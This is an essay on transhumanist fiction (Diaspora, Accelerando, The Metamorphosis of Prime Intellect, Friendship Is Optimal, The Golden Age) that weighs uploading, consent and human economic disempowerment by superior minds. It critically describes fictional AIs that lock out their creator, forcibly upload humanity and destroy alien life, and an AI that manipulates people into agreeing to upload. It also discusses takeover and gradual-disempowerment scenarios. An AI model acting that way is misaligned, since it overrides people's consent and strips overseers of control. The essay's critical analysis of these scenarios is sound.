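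Citizens also have far more room to explore. They can visit ten million kinds of virtual place or sensory world and see in radio waves and gamma rays. Yee notes that they can also directly modify their perception and reasoning, or clone themselves and sometimes merge the clones again. Karpal gives up his robot body after the burst and moves to Carter-Zimmerman because he thinks a mind that still thinks in terms of its body can't understand the deepest physics. Fleshers can explore by changing their genes, but the exuberants, who did this, ended up unable to understand one another.

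It is hard to weigh the two ways of life fairly when Egan kills off one side. The *Diaspora* page on All The Tropes, a fan-written wiki, complains that the early conflict between citizens and fleshers is so one-sided that Egan seems to be trying to become the Ayn Rand of transhumanism. The comparison is unkind but has some merit. Before the burst, fleshers had lived beside the polises for nine centuries, and many still declined to upload. The ordinary dangers were under control too. The asteroid in the first chapter might have hit Earth in 300,000 years, and the gleisners dealt with it anyway. Egan needed a disaster that contradicted the physics of his own fictional world to wipe out the fleshers.

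Egan told O'Keeffe that he wanted the reader to find it ordinary to be software and "very strange and limiting to have any kind of body". He didn't claim to be neutral, and told Pavón that a novelist has no duty to present every attitude to a subject in one book. He also expected people to find software the most convenient form in the long run, particularly for space travel, so the plot reflects something he believed.

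What happens to the citizens is a better defence. The burst frightens them too, and Carter-Zimmerman sends a thousand copies of itself towards the stars to find out why the theory failed. Inoshiro, unable to bear the deaths, installs a set of fixed beliefs that removes all concern for the physical world, and Yatima leaves Konishi for Carter-Zimmerman. Egan told Pavón that the novel shows dangerous extremes in both directions, and that people who ignore the external world put themselves at risk. So the novel is biased against a life confined to the surface of the Earth, and to a lesser degree against a life spent ignoring the physical universe.

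### Swapping the starting point

If we set the burst aside, the citizens and the fleshers look oddly alike, since hardly anyone in either group wants what the other has. Perhaps each group has found the life that suits it, or perhaps people just prefer whatever they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a way to tell such cases apart. Bostrom and Ord suspected that many objections to using drugs and genes to make people more intelligent came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the present one.

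Some of their evidence closely resembles Egan's world. Researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group that already had much more reliable power, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 per cent kept their own service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. The two groups are very unlikely to have had such opposite tastes before the power company gave them different service.

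The reversal test applies to someone who thinks that raising some quantity, such as intelligence, would make things worse overall. If they think lowering it would also make things worse, they need to explain why the present level happens to be best. A quantity that can take many values has only a few points from which a small step in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if we were already at one. People who can't give an explanation should suspect themselves of bias. The test doesn't prove them wrong, and Bostrom and Ord allow for good answers, such as the difficulty or harm involved in making the change.

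The dream apes pass this test on intelligence, because they thought less of it would be better and acted on that belief. The Culture does worse. Its people keep roughly the same intelligence for three centuries. Few try to raise it and presumably even fewer would agree to lower it, so they need to explain why their level is the right one.

The reversal test is harder to apply to uploading, because there is no continuous scale from flesh to software. Bostrom and Ord also warn that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, and uploading is among the largest. We can build a rough scale from the novel, running from statics through exuberants and gleisners to the citizens of Carter-Zimmerman, where simulated bodies are solid, and then to Konishi, where people regard simulated touch as a violation. An exuberant who refuses both to upload and to return to the static form has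 to defend a position in the middle, as does a citizen of Carter-Zimmerman who wants neither a robot body nor Konishi. A static can say that the original form is special because it is the original, but must then explain why that matters.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, comes closer to swapping the starting point. In it, a poison in the water will lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment can raise it just enough to compensate. Most people would take the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stay the same. If that is right, it would probably have been good to take the treatment even without the poison.

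Egan tells the first half of such a story, with the burst as the poison and uploading as the way people stay alive and thinking. In the second half, Earth would recover and the survivors would choose whether to go back to the flesh. If they stayed uploaded, that would be some reason to think uploading would have been good for them even without the burst. But Egan never restores Earth, which is still dying in 3015, so we don't find out. The parallel is also imperfect because uploading saves a flesher's life by destroying what the flesher wanted to keep.

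Even the complete test wouldn't settle what a person ought to choose for themselves. Bostrom and Ord mean it for judgements about what would be best overall, and they accept that people may grow attached to what they own without making any error. Students who receive a mug at random and then refuse to swap it for chocolate may just have become fond of the mug. In the same way, fleshers can be fond of their biological bodies, and citizens can be fond of living as software.

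Changing the body also changes the person doing the judging. Near the end of the book, Paolo is calmly preparing to end his life when he takes on an ancestral body. He starts to tremble and sweat, and quickly changes back. A critic in The New Atlantis says that his mind isn't afraid of dying but his body is. If fear of death comes with the flesh, fleshers and citizens won't weigh durability in the same way, and neither group can judge neutrally for the other.

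Yatima never chose to be software and has no flesh to miss. Likewise, a child born to the bridgers never chose flesh and has no life as software to miss. Both got their starting point by birth, somewhat like the students who were given mugs in the endowment-effect experiments, so their preferences are less a result of the sorting that followed the Introdus. Yet Konishi built Yatima with a taste for the library, and a flesher child inherits an appetite for food and touch.

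Orlando and Hermann have each lived both in a body and as software, so they should know most about how the two compare. Hermann uploaded in the original Introdus and joins the expedition to the stars long afterwards. But ve may not remember much about having a body, because ve has rebuilt vis personality so many times that ve describes verself as vis own great-great-grandchild.

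## Losing out to faster minds in Stross's Accelerando

The humans in *Accelerando* bring about their own decline, unlike the biological people in *Diaspora*, who die because two neutron stars collide. Stross's humans build software helpers, uploaded copies and automated companies because these are useful, and each new kind of mind uses matter and sunlight more efficiently than the one before. By the end of the century, most people have nothing to sell that the strongest minds want to buy, and those minds want to dismantle the planet where people live.

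Stross tells much of this through news bulletins in chapters set roughly a decade apart. The LessWrong post *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story* collects these bulletins, which show people falling behind faster minds in stages.

### From helpers to rivals

Stross measures thinking power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In the second chapter, the babies born in a day add 10²³ MIPS to the solar system, and so do the microprocessors made in a day. Two chapters later, nearly nine billion humans supply about 10²⁸ MIPS. The processors around them supply 10³³, and their number doubles every twenty million seconds (less than eight months). People have not become any less clever, but by these figures they do only about a hundred-thousandth of the solar system's thinking.

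At this stage most machines still work for people. Manfred Macx, who lives on gifts and reputation, has 64 small supercomputers sewn into his jacket and takes in more than a megabyte of text a day. His daughter Amber, in her early teens, runs half her mind on processors outside her skull. The extra hardware makes both of them far more capable, but it also means someone can steal part of their minds. In the third chapter, a mugger runs off with Manfred's stored memories and leaves him sitting on the pavement, wondering what has happened. A reader in the Hacker News thread *Accelerando (2005)*, started by eamag (2026), compared Manfred's glasses with today's AI agents, which also do research and errands for their owners.

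The first uploads are the lobsters. Manfred arranges their freedom in return for help running a factory in space. They also insist that copies of themselves be beamed out of the solar system, and one of Amber's friends later remarks that nobody can blame them. Later, Amber and 62 other people send uploaded copies of themselves to a brown dwarf, a dim failed star, about three light years away, in a ship the size of a drinks can.

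Companies take longer to become dangerous. In the first chapter, the fragments of Microsoft create and swap subsidiaries so quickly that tax demands arrive at firms that no longer exist. In the second, Stross sends Manfred to Rome to "set the companies free". Amber escapes her mother as a teenager by enslaving herself through a shell company in Yemen. By the sixth chapter, companies are self-aware and hunt on the net as "corporate carnivores". Real companies can already own property, sign contracts and sue, so one that learned to run itself would have the legal powers it needed to compete with people. The refugees on Saturn eventually make it a crime to form a limited liability company.

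A consortium of energy brokers then breaks up Mercury. The pieces begin a Matrioshka brain, a set of computing shells around the sun, nested like Russian dolls and powered by sunlight. When the shells hold barely a thousandth of the planets' mass, they already run at 10⁴² MIPS, a billion times the figure from Amber's teens. The fast minds want more matter because people make "notoriously poor use" of the silicon and rare elements in the Earth, which could be used for thinking instead.

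Much of the harm to people is a side effect of building computers in the path of sunlight. By the eighth chapter, the half-built brain darkens the Earth's sky, and plants that people eat die because too little short-wavelength light gets through.

### Economics 2.0

In the seventh chapter, a set of resource-allocation algorithms called Economics 2.0 makes capitalism obsolete. Marszalski points out in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* that mercantilists, Marxists and Keynesians alike treated the economy as something people do to satisfy human needs. Economics 2.0 has no such purpose. According to an information leaflet for new arrivals on Saturn, it is more efficient than the old system, Economics 1.0, and the worlds that use it are richer, but nobody can truly take part without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery".

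To trade in Economics 2.0, a person must therefore change so much that they are no longer the same person. Outsiders can still sign contracts with entities that use the system, but the leaflet lists this as legal but stupid, along with murder and buying bridges. The refugees keep Economics 1.0. Their city gives everybody free food, housing, clothing and monster trucks, so they are wealthy by any earlier standard, though very poor compared with their neighbours.

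Amber's return from the brown dwarf shows how badly people can do even when everyone obeys the law. The version of her that stayed at home had married, had a son, gone bankrupt and died. A law makes copies of a person liable for each other's debts, because people had been killing themselves temporarily to escape bankruptcy. The son, Sirhan, claims nearly twenty years of child support from a mother who has never met him. With compound interest over the 28 years she has been away, he theoretically owns her ship several times over, and she can't afford bodies for her crew. The law had a sensible aim, but its makers probably never considered a situation like hers.

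By the eighth chapter, Economics 2.0 is also going out of date, as its users are forced to keep changing to survive. Amber's crew had already found an alien Matrioshka brain in the brown dwarf's network. Its builders had vanished, and the sentient companies and scavengers living in what was left tried to use the visitors as money. A passage that one reader quotes under the LessWrong post describes how civilisations in general turn their matter into computers and stay close to their star, where communication is fastest, until competition for resources produces something that makes them obsolete. The Vile Offspring, the minds that displace humanity, may be displaced in the same way.

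### The resimulated dead

Most of the leaflet's readers remember dying. They are resimulated, meaning that the great minds of the inner solar system have reconstructed them from records. Such a mind starts with a well-documented historical person and works backwards from the person's writings, and from a genome inferred from their relatives' descendants, to a description of a brain that could have produced those writings. It runs this brain through a life and then, for reasons nobody knows, transmits the result to Saturn, where charities supply a body.

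Resimulation starts from documents rather than a scan of a real brain, and many different people could have written the same letters. Resimulated people are therefore new people. According to the leaflet, their memories, including the memory of dying, are fabrications, and "this is the first time you have ever been alive". They have no right to their originals' property and may use the original's name only if the original is confirmed dead. They are otherwise free but need to register quickly as citizens, because an unregistered person may have to prove that they are sapient.

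The leaflet lists several possible motives, including historical study, entertainment, revenge and economic forgery. The Offspring keep sending more copies. In his LessWrong comment, Stross likens the flood to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker disables a computer by sending it more requests than it can handle. The comparison is apt because the city feeds and houses every arrival, and that generosity makes it vulnerable.

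### How many people are left?

The fall from ten billion humans at the peak to two billion in the wreckage isn't a death toll, because the two billion are presumably the two in ten who stayed out of the change. The other eight billion joined a society without bodies where, according to Stross's bulletin, death no longer exists and a million human civilisations live in a corner of the new world-mind.

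The novel's later population totals hardly fall. In the seventh chapter, some eleven billion people are "in various states of life and undeath". In the eighth, the population is either six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether one counts divided copies of posthumans and the Offspring's simulations of the dead. Most people with bodies still live on Earth, and a few million have reached Saturn's floating cities.

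These numbers don't match Stross's comment that most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, with only refugees left in the far corners of the solar system. Part of the difference may lie in what counts as a human. If the eight billion changed until nothing recognisable was left, they would still count as minds but not as humans. Stross also says that the narrator is Aineko, the robot cat, who wants something from people and so may not give honest totals. The text offers some support for Aineko as narrator, since Sirhan plans to write a history of three generations of his family from the cat's viewpoint, which would be a book much like *Accelerando*.

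### Hopeful and bleak readings

Stross has argued against the cheerful reading of the novel for years. In 2013 blog notes, he described it as a book that looks optimistic while horrible things happen in the background. He compared people to the dodo, a slow and tasty resource, and called the body of the cat, Aineko, a sock puppet belonging to "an abusive monster". In his LessWrong comment he went further, saying that the survivors in the last chapter are not even themselves. Aineko is running them as simulations for its own reasons. On Hacker News, cstross described what remembers them as "something arguably not alive". Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* quotes his complaint that readers of the novel write to him assuming he is a zealot who expects the Singularity soon.

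Many readers see the book differently. Fourmilab's review calls it the story of the human species' transcendence. The SF Encyclopedia finds that its characters keep their essential humanity through uploading and reincarnation. Kara.Reviews finds it fun and optimistic in one sense and twisted and dark in another, which is probably the fairest short description. Even according to the LessWrong post, humans would do worse in reality than in the novel.

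The last chapter gives some support to hopeful readers. Centuries later, people live in orbiting colonies around the brown dwarf and travel between them through wormholes. They have families, and their grandparents would mostly recognise them. Stross's bulletin even suggests that not being too intelligent has advantages. The scene doesn't force a reader to conclude that these people are simulations. Even if they are, it isn't obvious that they count as dead, because the novel treats uploaded people as real for several chapters. Stross's gloomier view depends on who controls the simulation and on whether these are the same people who fled. A reader who thinks that a faithful copy of a person is that person could accept everything he says about the cat and still find the ending partly happy.

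The survivors have also found a place that nobody else wants. As a commenter under the LessWrong post recalls, the fastest minds change so quickly that leaving the centre even briefly would ruin them, and by the time a probe reached another star, the economy that sent it would have changed a billion times over. The commenter doesn't believe this would keep them at the centre, because a mind that cared only about the next moment could still buy a contract whose value depended on a slightly later contract, and so on until the last one gave a claim to the distant star. The post's writer objects more simply that a single mind that wanted to expand would be enough to put everyone else's matter at risk.

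### The competition argument

Stross's future doesn't depend on his particular technologies. The reasoning behind it goes roughly as follows:

1. Minds descended from software can do far more than humans with the same matter and energy.
2. They want more matter and energy than they have.
3. Those who can do more with a resource will usually outbid, or overpower, those who can do less.
4. Humans need a certain amount of the same resource to stay alive.
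5. Nothing reserves that amount for them.
6. Humans therefore lose what they need and dwindle, even if no one wants them dead.

Banks rejects the second step because he thinks a sensible AI would find endless copying boring. That may be true of most minds, but a few powerful ones that want more would set the price of resources for everybody.

Economists have long held that stronger producers need not drive out weaker ones. In 1817, David Ricardo argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The gains depend on how much of one good each must give up to make another, and the weaker country has a comparative advantage in the good for which it gives up less than the stronger one does.

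Suppose a mind can turn one unit of energy into 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can turn one unit into one widget or one gadget. For every widget it makes, the mind gives up two gadgets it could have made, while the human gives up only one. If they trade at 1.5 gadgets per widget, the human can make a widget and exchange it for 1.5 gadgets, instead of making one gadget alone. The mind gets a widget for 1.5 gadgets instead of giving up two to make it. Both are better off, so there is work for the human, however superior the mind.

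But the mind saves only half a gadget, which it could make with a four-thousandth of a unit of energy. If finding the human, explaining the job and checking the result takes more energy than that, the mind will do without the human. Minds that think millions of times faster than people might lose more than that just by waiting for a reply.

The human is worse off if energy is for sale. So far the human has had a unit of energy that nobody else could use. Suppose instead that a human must buy one unit a day to live and work. Minds will bid up to 2,000 gadgets for it, because they can make that many with it. The human makes one widget a day, and no mind will pay more than two gadgets for a widget, since it can make its own by giving up only two gadgets. A day's wage therefore buys at most a thousandth of the energy the worker needs that day. The human will starve on this wage, despite still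 having a comparative advantage and a job offer.

This depends on both sides needing the same scarce resource. If the minds ran short of something that people don't need, such as a special kind of chip, they might leave plenty of cheap energy and food. Their own time would be valuable, so it would make sense for them to pay humans to do lesser jobs. In *Accelerando* nearly any solid matter can become a computer and every computer needs sunlight, so people and minds compete for the same things, and Ricardo's argument, though sound, doesn't save anyone.

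Uploading would help for a while, because someone who became software could survive on the wage if they could live on less than a thousandth of a unit. But software workers can copy themselves, and the copies would compete for the same jobs.

### Owning instead of earning

A human who owns energy is much better off than one who has to buy it. Someone with a secure supply of one unit a day can live on it and ignore the wage. Someone with two units can live on the first and sell the second for up to 2,000 gadgets, a thousand times the most they could earn by working. Competition raises the value of their property even as it makes their labour worthless. The fifth step of the argument is therefore the important one, and whether people fade depends mostly on whether they can keep what they own.

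The economist Robin Hanson, whose blog quoted Stross's complaint about his readers, worked out a future of this kind in *The Age of Em* (2016). In Hanson's scenario, firms scan the brains of a few hundred highly productive people and make enormous numbers of working uploads, called ems (short for emulations). Because anyone can make another worker for the price of the hardware, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Most ems work most of the time. The economy doubles every month or so, and ordinary humans can no longer earn a living. They retire on shares, land and other assets, whose value grows with the economy. People without assets, insurance or charity may starve.

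Hanson's ems are also faster than humans, but his future is much kinder to humans with property. His ems have human personalities and use recognisable markets and law. He argues that they would be reluctant to rob the retired humans because they rely on the same legal and financial system to protect their dealings with each other, and letting one group be plundered would make that system less safe for everyone. This is a reasonable argument, and people already behave in a similar way, since workers don't usually seize the savings of pensioners who have stopped producing anything.

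Economics 2.0 removes the condition Hanson relies on. When the strongest minds trade by rules that humans can't use, they no longer need the humans' courts or contracts, and they can break those contracts without threatening their own. Hanson's age of em also might last only a year or two by the calendar, though far longer for the ems, and he doesn't claim to know what follows. One could read *Accelerando* as a guess about the next stage, in which the workers stop being recognisably human. The LessWrong post makes the opposite complaint, that Stross ignores Hanson's point about what happens once all matter has an owner and populations can still grow. Everyone's standard of living, including the winners', would then sink towards subsistence.

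Even secure ownership can fail to protect people from ordinary things like taxes and debts. A machine mind would hardly notice a one per cent tax on all energy, but a human living on exactly one unit a day would have to buy back a hundredth of a unit, at a price of 20 gadgets, on a wage of at most two. Amber loses everything to a debt rule that applies equally to everybody. The owners of farmland on Earth keep their land but lose the sunlight. To protect people, property law would have to cover the light and air they rely on, limit taxes and debts on what they need to live, and keep them from signing contracts they can't understand.

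### Institutions that stop needing people

Such laws would have to stay in force for a very long time, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) doubts that human institutions would maintain them. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI gradually takes over these roles, the institutions lose much of their reason to respond to human wishes. The losses would reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to shape the laws, and states that no longer need voters' taxes would have less reason to resist. Humans might eventually be unable to recover control, even if no AI ever tried to seize it.

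This is close to Stross's plot without the dismantled planets. His companies become persons gradually, through changes that are each useful to somebody, and by the time they turn predatory there has been no obvious point at which people could have refused. The main difference is that Kulveit and colleagues assume only AI that can substitute well enough for people in most roles, rather than minds beyond human understanding. Their argument also undermines Hanson's answer, because it makes the safety of property depend on the same institutions that are slipping out of human control.

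Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on LessWrong soon after the paper appeared that he doubted this would happen if AI systems could be made cheaply and reliably to do what their users intend. People could then ask their own AIs where events were heading and have them bargain, vote and invest on their behalf. This is a strong reply for people who still own something or have a vote that counts, but a weaker one for everyone else, since even an honest adviser can't do much for a client with nothing to bargain with. People who let their AIs act without asking would also tend to outcompete people who insisted on understanding each decision first. Perhaps everyone could agree to slow down, but their AIs would have to arrange that with one another, and Greenblatt assumes they could.

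### What a guardian would change

A guardian would directly counter the fifth step. It would reserve what humans need and be strong enough to stop others from taking it, so people wouldn't have to earn a living or defend their property in court. Banks's Minds do this for the Culture with little effort.

A guardian has to use resources on humans that its rivals can keep for themselves. If two minds grow at the same rate, but one gives up one per cent of everything it has after each round of growth, it will have only about 37 per cent as much as the other after a hundred rounds. However, the resources needed to look after a fixed number of people don't increase as the guardian grows. Ten billion humans might be a heavy burden on a young mind but a negligible one for a mind that had taken apart Mercury. A guardian that survived the early rounds could probably keep looking after people indefinitely,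 provided that the human population didn't keep growing too.

The refugees on Saturn do have a guardian of sorts in Aineko, the superhuman intelligence that runs their city. Their leaflet says that this intelligence chooses to associate with humans and that the city's mission is to preserve them against attack. Aineko is a great improvement on the expert systems that ran the city before.

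## Stories in which a benevolent machine uploads people

Aineko looks after the refugees on Saturn for reasons of its own, but in three other works the superior machines want people to do well, and people can also live as software. Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. John C. Wright's *The Golden Age*, the first novel of a trilogy, also appeared in 2002. *Friendship Is Optimal*, by the fan-fiction writer Iceman, followed in 2012.

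None of the three main novels has a kind machine that also wants people to upload. In the stories by Williams and Iceman, the benevolent machine also runs the software world and thinks people would be better off inside it, so how it gets them to move there matters a great deal.

### A rule that outweighs permission

Lawrence, the computer scientist in Williams's novel, builds Prime Intellect around the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov devised for his stories. A robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Lawrence first sees the First Law override the Second after a gunman shoots at him in a television studio. Prime Intellect refuses to appear on stage with him again, even under a direct order, which annoys him but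 also makes him rather proud.

In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the machine then learns to move and rebuild matter at will by exploiting an odd physical effect in its own chips. In a nearby hospital it finds Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old with cancer in every organ, whose heart has just stopped after a morphine overdose. Without asking anybody, it restarts her heart and removes every molecule of morphine, then the tumours. Removing the morphine brings back her pain, which the machine doesn't notice. It learns from a medical encyclopedia that Caroline is also dying of old age, and that everyone else will too unless something prevents it.

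Meanwhile, Lawrence tries to add a permission requirement to the First Law. The machine accepts a rule against altering a person's position, composition or other characteristics without permission, and another against interpreting people's minds to predict their actions. It rejects a rule against using technology on a person's surroundings without permission, because that conflicts with something the First Law is already making it do.

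Prime Intellect moves all of humanity into software despite the first of these rules, probably because of the way it weighs its duties. For each law, it divides the harm of acting by the harm of not acting, and it must act whenever the result is below one. Lawrence's new rule makes altering someone without permission a violation of severity two, while causing a death is severity one, the worst. Williams doesn't give the full calculation, but if moving a person without permission counts as 1 and letting that person die counts as 10, the ratio is 0.1 and the machine must move them. The lack of permission only adds to the harm of acting, so a large enough harm from not acting will always outweigh it.

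The result is the Change, in which Prime Intellect replaces the physical universe with Cyberspace, a world it controls completely and where anyone who dies immediately comes back to life. Lawrence later says Prime Intellect did this on its own initiative and against his wishes.

The best defence of Prime Intellect, that asking for consent takes time, covers only people in immediate danger. More than a hundred thousand people died every day in the late 1980s, when the novel's Change takes place, and many of them could not have answered. But Prime Intellect could have kept the dying alive where they were, as it did with Caroline, and asked everybody else. Emergency doctors also act without consent, but their patients can refuse further treatment on waking, whereas nobody can refuse the Change afterwards because, according to Lawrence, there are no longer enough resources to undo it.

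Prime Intellect's benevolence also extends only to humans, and Lawrence's definition of "human" excluded aliens. Some four hundred other worlds had life on them, and Prime Intellect shut them all down because they might one day have threatened humanity. It treated a very small risk of a very great harm as reason enough.

### Caroline's case against the machine

Caroline, young again and unable to die, spends nearly six centuries hating Cyberspace. She thinks Prime Intellect has murdered the aliens, and that people can't be human without something to fight, resist or work for. After half a year at sea in a boat she welded herself, she reaches the remote island where Lawrence lives and finds that he has no power over his creation. It locked him out of its settings on the night it saved her, and he can only watch its internal numbers.

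Williams makes the machine's definition of a human being its weak point. Some people in Cyberspace have turned themselves into animals or given up bodies altogether, so Prime Intellect can't define humans by their form. It counts as human anything that began in a body and has had wants for it to satisfy ever since. Caroline points out that this is circular, because the Laws tell the machine to serve humans and it counts as human whoever it serves.

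The hardest cases are people who found the pleasure centres of their brains by asking Prime Intellect to stimulate one neuron after another. They will now do nothing but have those centres stimulated forever. Lawrence's privacy rule doesn't prevent this, because they ask for a physical act that doesn't require the machine to interpret their minds. Prime Intellect still counts them as human, but it has doubts.

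AnneMarie, the nurse who used to steal Caroline's painkillers, entered a Death Jockey contract with her. In these contracts, a person orders Prime Intellect in advance to ignore their later pleas, so that they can suffer and die before it revives them. AnneMarie's contract had no end date, and Caroline drove her insane. AnneMarie had consented, but in doing so she gave up the chance to change her mind. Prime Intellect afterwards insisted on time limits.

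Lawrence can see the ratio for reversing the Change, which stood at about 37 before AnneMarie's collapse and is 4.6 when Caroline first sees it. The ratio falls to 3.8 when she tells Prime Intellect that she has not been human since the Change. She then argues that, given eternity, everyone will fall into permanent pleasure, that people in that state are as good as dead, and that the Change will therefore cause more death than it prevented. The ratio settles at 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees, which lowers it to 1.002, and then asks Prime Intellect to begin stimulating his pleasure centre. The ratio reaches 0.999 and Cyberspace collapses.

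Caroline's argument persuades the machine, but it is weaker than it looks. Her conclusion follows if everyone has the same fixed chance of falling into the trap. If that chance is, say, one in 10,000 each year, about 37 per cent will still be free after 10,000 years and only about one in 22,000 after 100,000 years. But the chance need not be the same for everyone. The people most easily tempted fall first, and some of the others may never fall. Even if everyone did, people on the old Earth died too, mostly before they were eighty, and her comparison counts deaths without considering how long people lived first. The frozen aliens are a better reason to reverse the Change, since they had no long life in return.

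Lawrence and Caroline end up in an empty natural world, apparently mortal again, and discover that another day of life is worth working for. In *Technical Background*, Williams says he doesn't long to join them there and that the book ends with a question he can't answer.

### Four grades of consent

Moving people into Cyberspace is compelled uploading, because it happens whatever they say. Uploading is an offer when a machine explains what is available, answers questions and leaves the person's other choices as they were. In a short story in the online magazine Strange Horizons, a caretaker AI called Allocator makes such an offer, though only for a visit to a simulation. It promises a newcomer, Charlie, that he will be in no danger and can come back at any time, then asks whether he consents, and he says he supposes so. The Culture also offers transcription into an AI in this way.

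Between these extremes, a machine can persuade people to upload or pressure them into it. Persuasion changes what people believe about uploading but leaves refusal as comfortable as before, while pressure makes refusal less comfortable. A machine can apply pressure deliberately or let it build up when it could easily relieve it.

The grades matter because a yes means something different in each. Accepting a plain offer shows that a person prefers being software to the life they already had, while accepting under pressure, as Egan's dying fleshers do, shows only that they prefer it to the life they had left. Persuasion is harder to judge, because a yes after a fair argument may be better informed than a yes to a bare offer, but only if the person can spot a bad argument.

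### An AI that needs a yes

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its *My Little Pony* cartoon, and Hanna, a leading AI expert who heads the studio, builds an AI to play the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. According to TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices, this Celest-A.I. has one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, and promises that the process will be "completely consensual". It comes to believe that it can do this best by uploading people into the game's world, Equestria, where they live as ponies. It can upload only people who have said aloud that they agree.

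Celest-A.I. keeps the rule that people must say yes before it uploads them, but the rule protects almost nobody because it doesn't limit how the AI gets them to agree. Celest-A.I. understands human psychology, thinks far faster than people do and has growing influence over the world outside the game. TV Tropes notes that it could therefore arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, however reluctant at first, and gives its manipulation of a man called Lars as the example. Because the AI wants to upload everybody, the rule gives it a reason to manipulate people into agreeing.

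We normally treat consent as evidence that a choice suits the person making it. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad for a customer, and an ordinary salesman persuades 60 per cent of the people it would suit and 20 per cent of those it wouldn't. A yes then raises the chance that it suits the customer from one in two to three in four. If a far better salesman persuades 99 per cent of the first group and 98 per cent of the second, the chance after a yes is still almost exactly one in two. The customer feels as sure as before, and probably surer, but their agreement is now almost no evidence that the product is good for them.

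Celest-A.I. can also ask again whenever someone refuses, whereas agreeing to upload is irreversible. If a person has a one per cent chance of giving in each month, the chance that they will have done so is 70 per cent after ten years and 97 per cent after thirty. Caroline's argument about eternity is much stronger here than in her own story, because Prime Intellect never tries to talk anyone into permanent pleasure, while Celest-A.I. can keep improving its methods of persuasion.

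Persuasion also turns into pressure without any threat. In a town of a hundred people, one might want to upload, a second might go once one person has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on. The AI has to persuade only the first, and everybody ends up leaving, although ninety-nine of them would have stayed if the others had. Each person who refuses also needs doctors, farmers and electricians, who may not refuse. The holdouts in Iceman's story watch civilisation slowly collapse around them. In *Always Say No*, a spin-off by another writer, Defoloce, civilisation has all but gone, and the AI recruits a former soldier, Greg, to reach people who are now willing to upload, according to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* page. Their willingness may be real, but by then they have little to stay for.

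Celest-A.I. has a good defence for persuading people to upload. It keeps its promise to satisfy their values, as far as they can tell once uploaded, and it offers them a far longer life than their bodies could. A friend who knows us well and talks us out of smoking hasn't wronged us, even if we could never have won the argument. On this view, skilled persuasion is harmless when it leads to something good, and the AI knows better than we do what would satisfy us.

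Everything then depends on the drive, though. We can sometimes tell when a friend's advice is bad and ignore it, but nobody can do that with Celest-A.I., so the consent rule won't catch any mistake Hanna made when she wrote the drive. The ponies are a fairly clear sign of a mistake, because they are there to suit a toy company's game. Celest-A.I. gives people who value friendship but would hate to be ponies the same sales pitch as everyone else.

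The writer Gwern reports in *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fans, that Iceman's story split readers about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. He says a typical reaction was that it would be hell, "but it's better than our world today". That position is consistent, because a person can think Equestria better than an ordinary life and still object to the way people get there. According to TV Tropes, the story is meant as cosmic horror, and some readers needed this explained to them.

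### What property rights change

Wright's machine intelligences, the Sophotechs, are also far more capable than the people they advise, but they do not govern them. *The Golden Age* is set tens of thousands of years from now, in a rich society that spans the solar system and runs almost entirely on voluntary agreements. People own their bodies, their memories and the stored copies of their minds, and they move between flesh, borrowed bodies and software as they like. Prime Intellect weighs a person's consent against other considerations, but the Sophotechs cannot override a refusal. A Sophotech may warn someone who is making a terrible mistake, but must let them make it.

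In Wright's story, a court has to decide whether a copied person is the original because the answer determines who owns his property. Helion, the father of the hero Phaethon, has died in an accident at the sun, and the stored copy that replaced him lacks the memory of his last hour. If the court decides that the copy is somebody else, Phaethon inherits an enormous fortune. Egan could leave this question out of *Diaspora* because hardly anything of value there depends on the answer.

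The rights also protect choices that look disastrous. Phaethon discovers that he agreed to have much of his memory removed, and the agreement binds him even though he can't remember making it. His wife, Daphne, has left him for a permanent dream, and the Sophotech that looks after her won't let him wake her because she never gave permission. Her situation is similar to that of AnneMarie, who will also never come back. The same veto that would stop a machine from uploading Phaethon against his will stops him from rescuing Daphne. Wright's defenders can say that the alternative is to let somebody else decide which lives are worth waking people from, as Caroline would presumably be willing to do.

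The rights do not protect people from social pressure. Phaethon breaks the agreement when he recovers his memories, and the Hortators, a private body that guards public morals, call on everyone to shun him. His property rights do not oblige anyone to sell him anything. Almost everyone stops dealing with him, and without any use of force he loses the services that his immortality depends on, including the stored copy that would bring him back from death.

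Celest-A.I. could probably do most of its uploading in this society legally. It could make its case to each person, and it could buy and close the farms and power stations that holdouts rely on. Rights of this kind rule out forced uploading but do little about other ways of getting people to agree. To keep refusal possible, people would also need something such as a guaranteed living outside the software world for anyone who wants to stay there.

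The many Sophotechs in Wright's world give people one real protection against a superior persuader. A person who can't judge an argument from one Sophotech can ask another to check it, much as a patient gets a second opinion without studying medicine. This works only if the Sophotechs are independent and at least one would point out bad advice. Iceman's world has a single AI, so its people have no one else of that ability to ask.

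### Whose values the machine satisfies

Even an honest machine that wants to satisfy people's values must decide which values count, because living under its care will change them. Suppose a man in Equestria wants to write a great novel. The AI could teach him to write one, but that would take the most effort and perhaps decades. It could instead surround him with readers who love whatever he writes, or gradually weaken his ambition until he is content with what he has already written. He would end up satisfied each time, but only the teaching would give him what he wanted. An instruction to satisfy values doesn't specify which of these the machine should choose.

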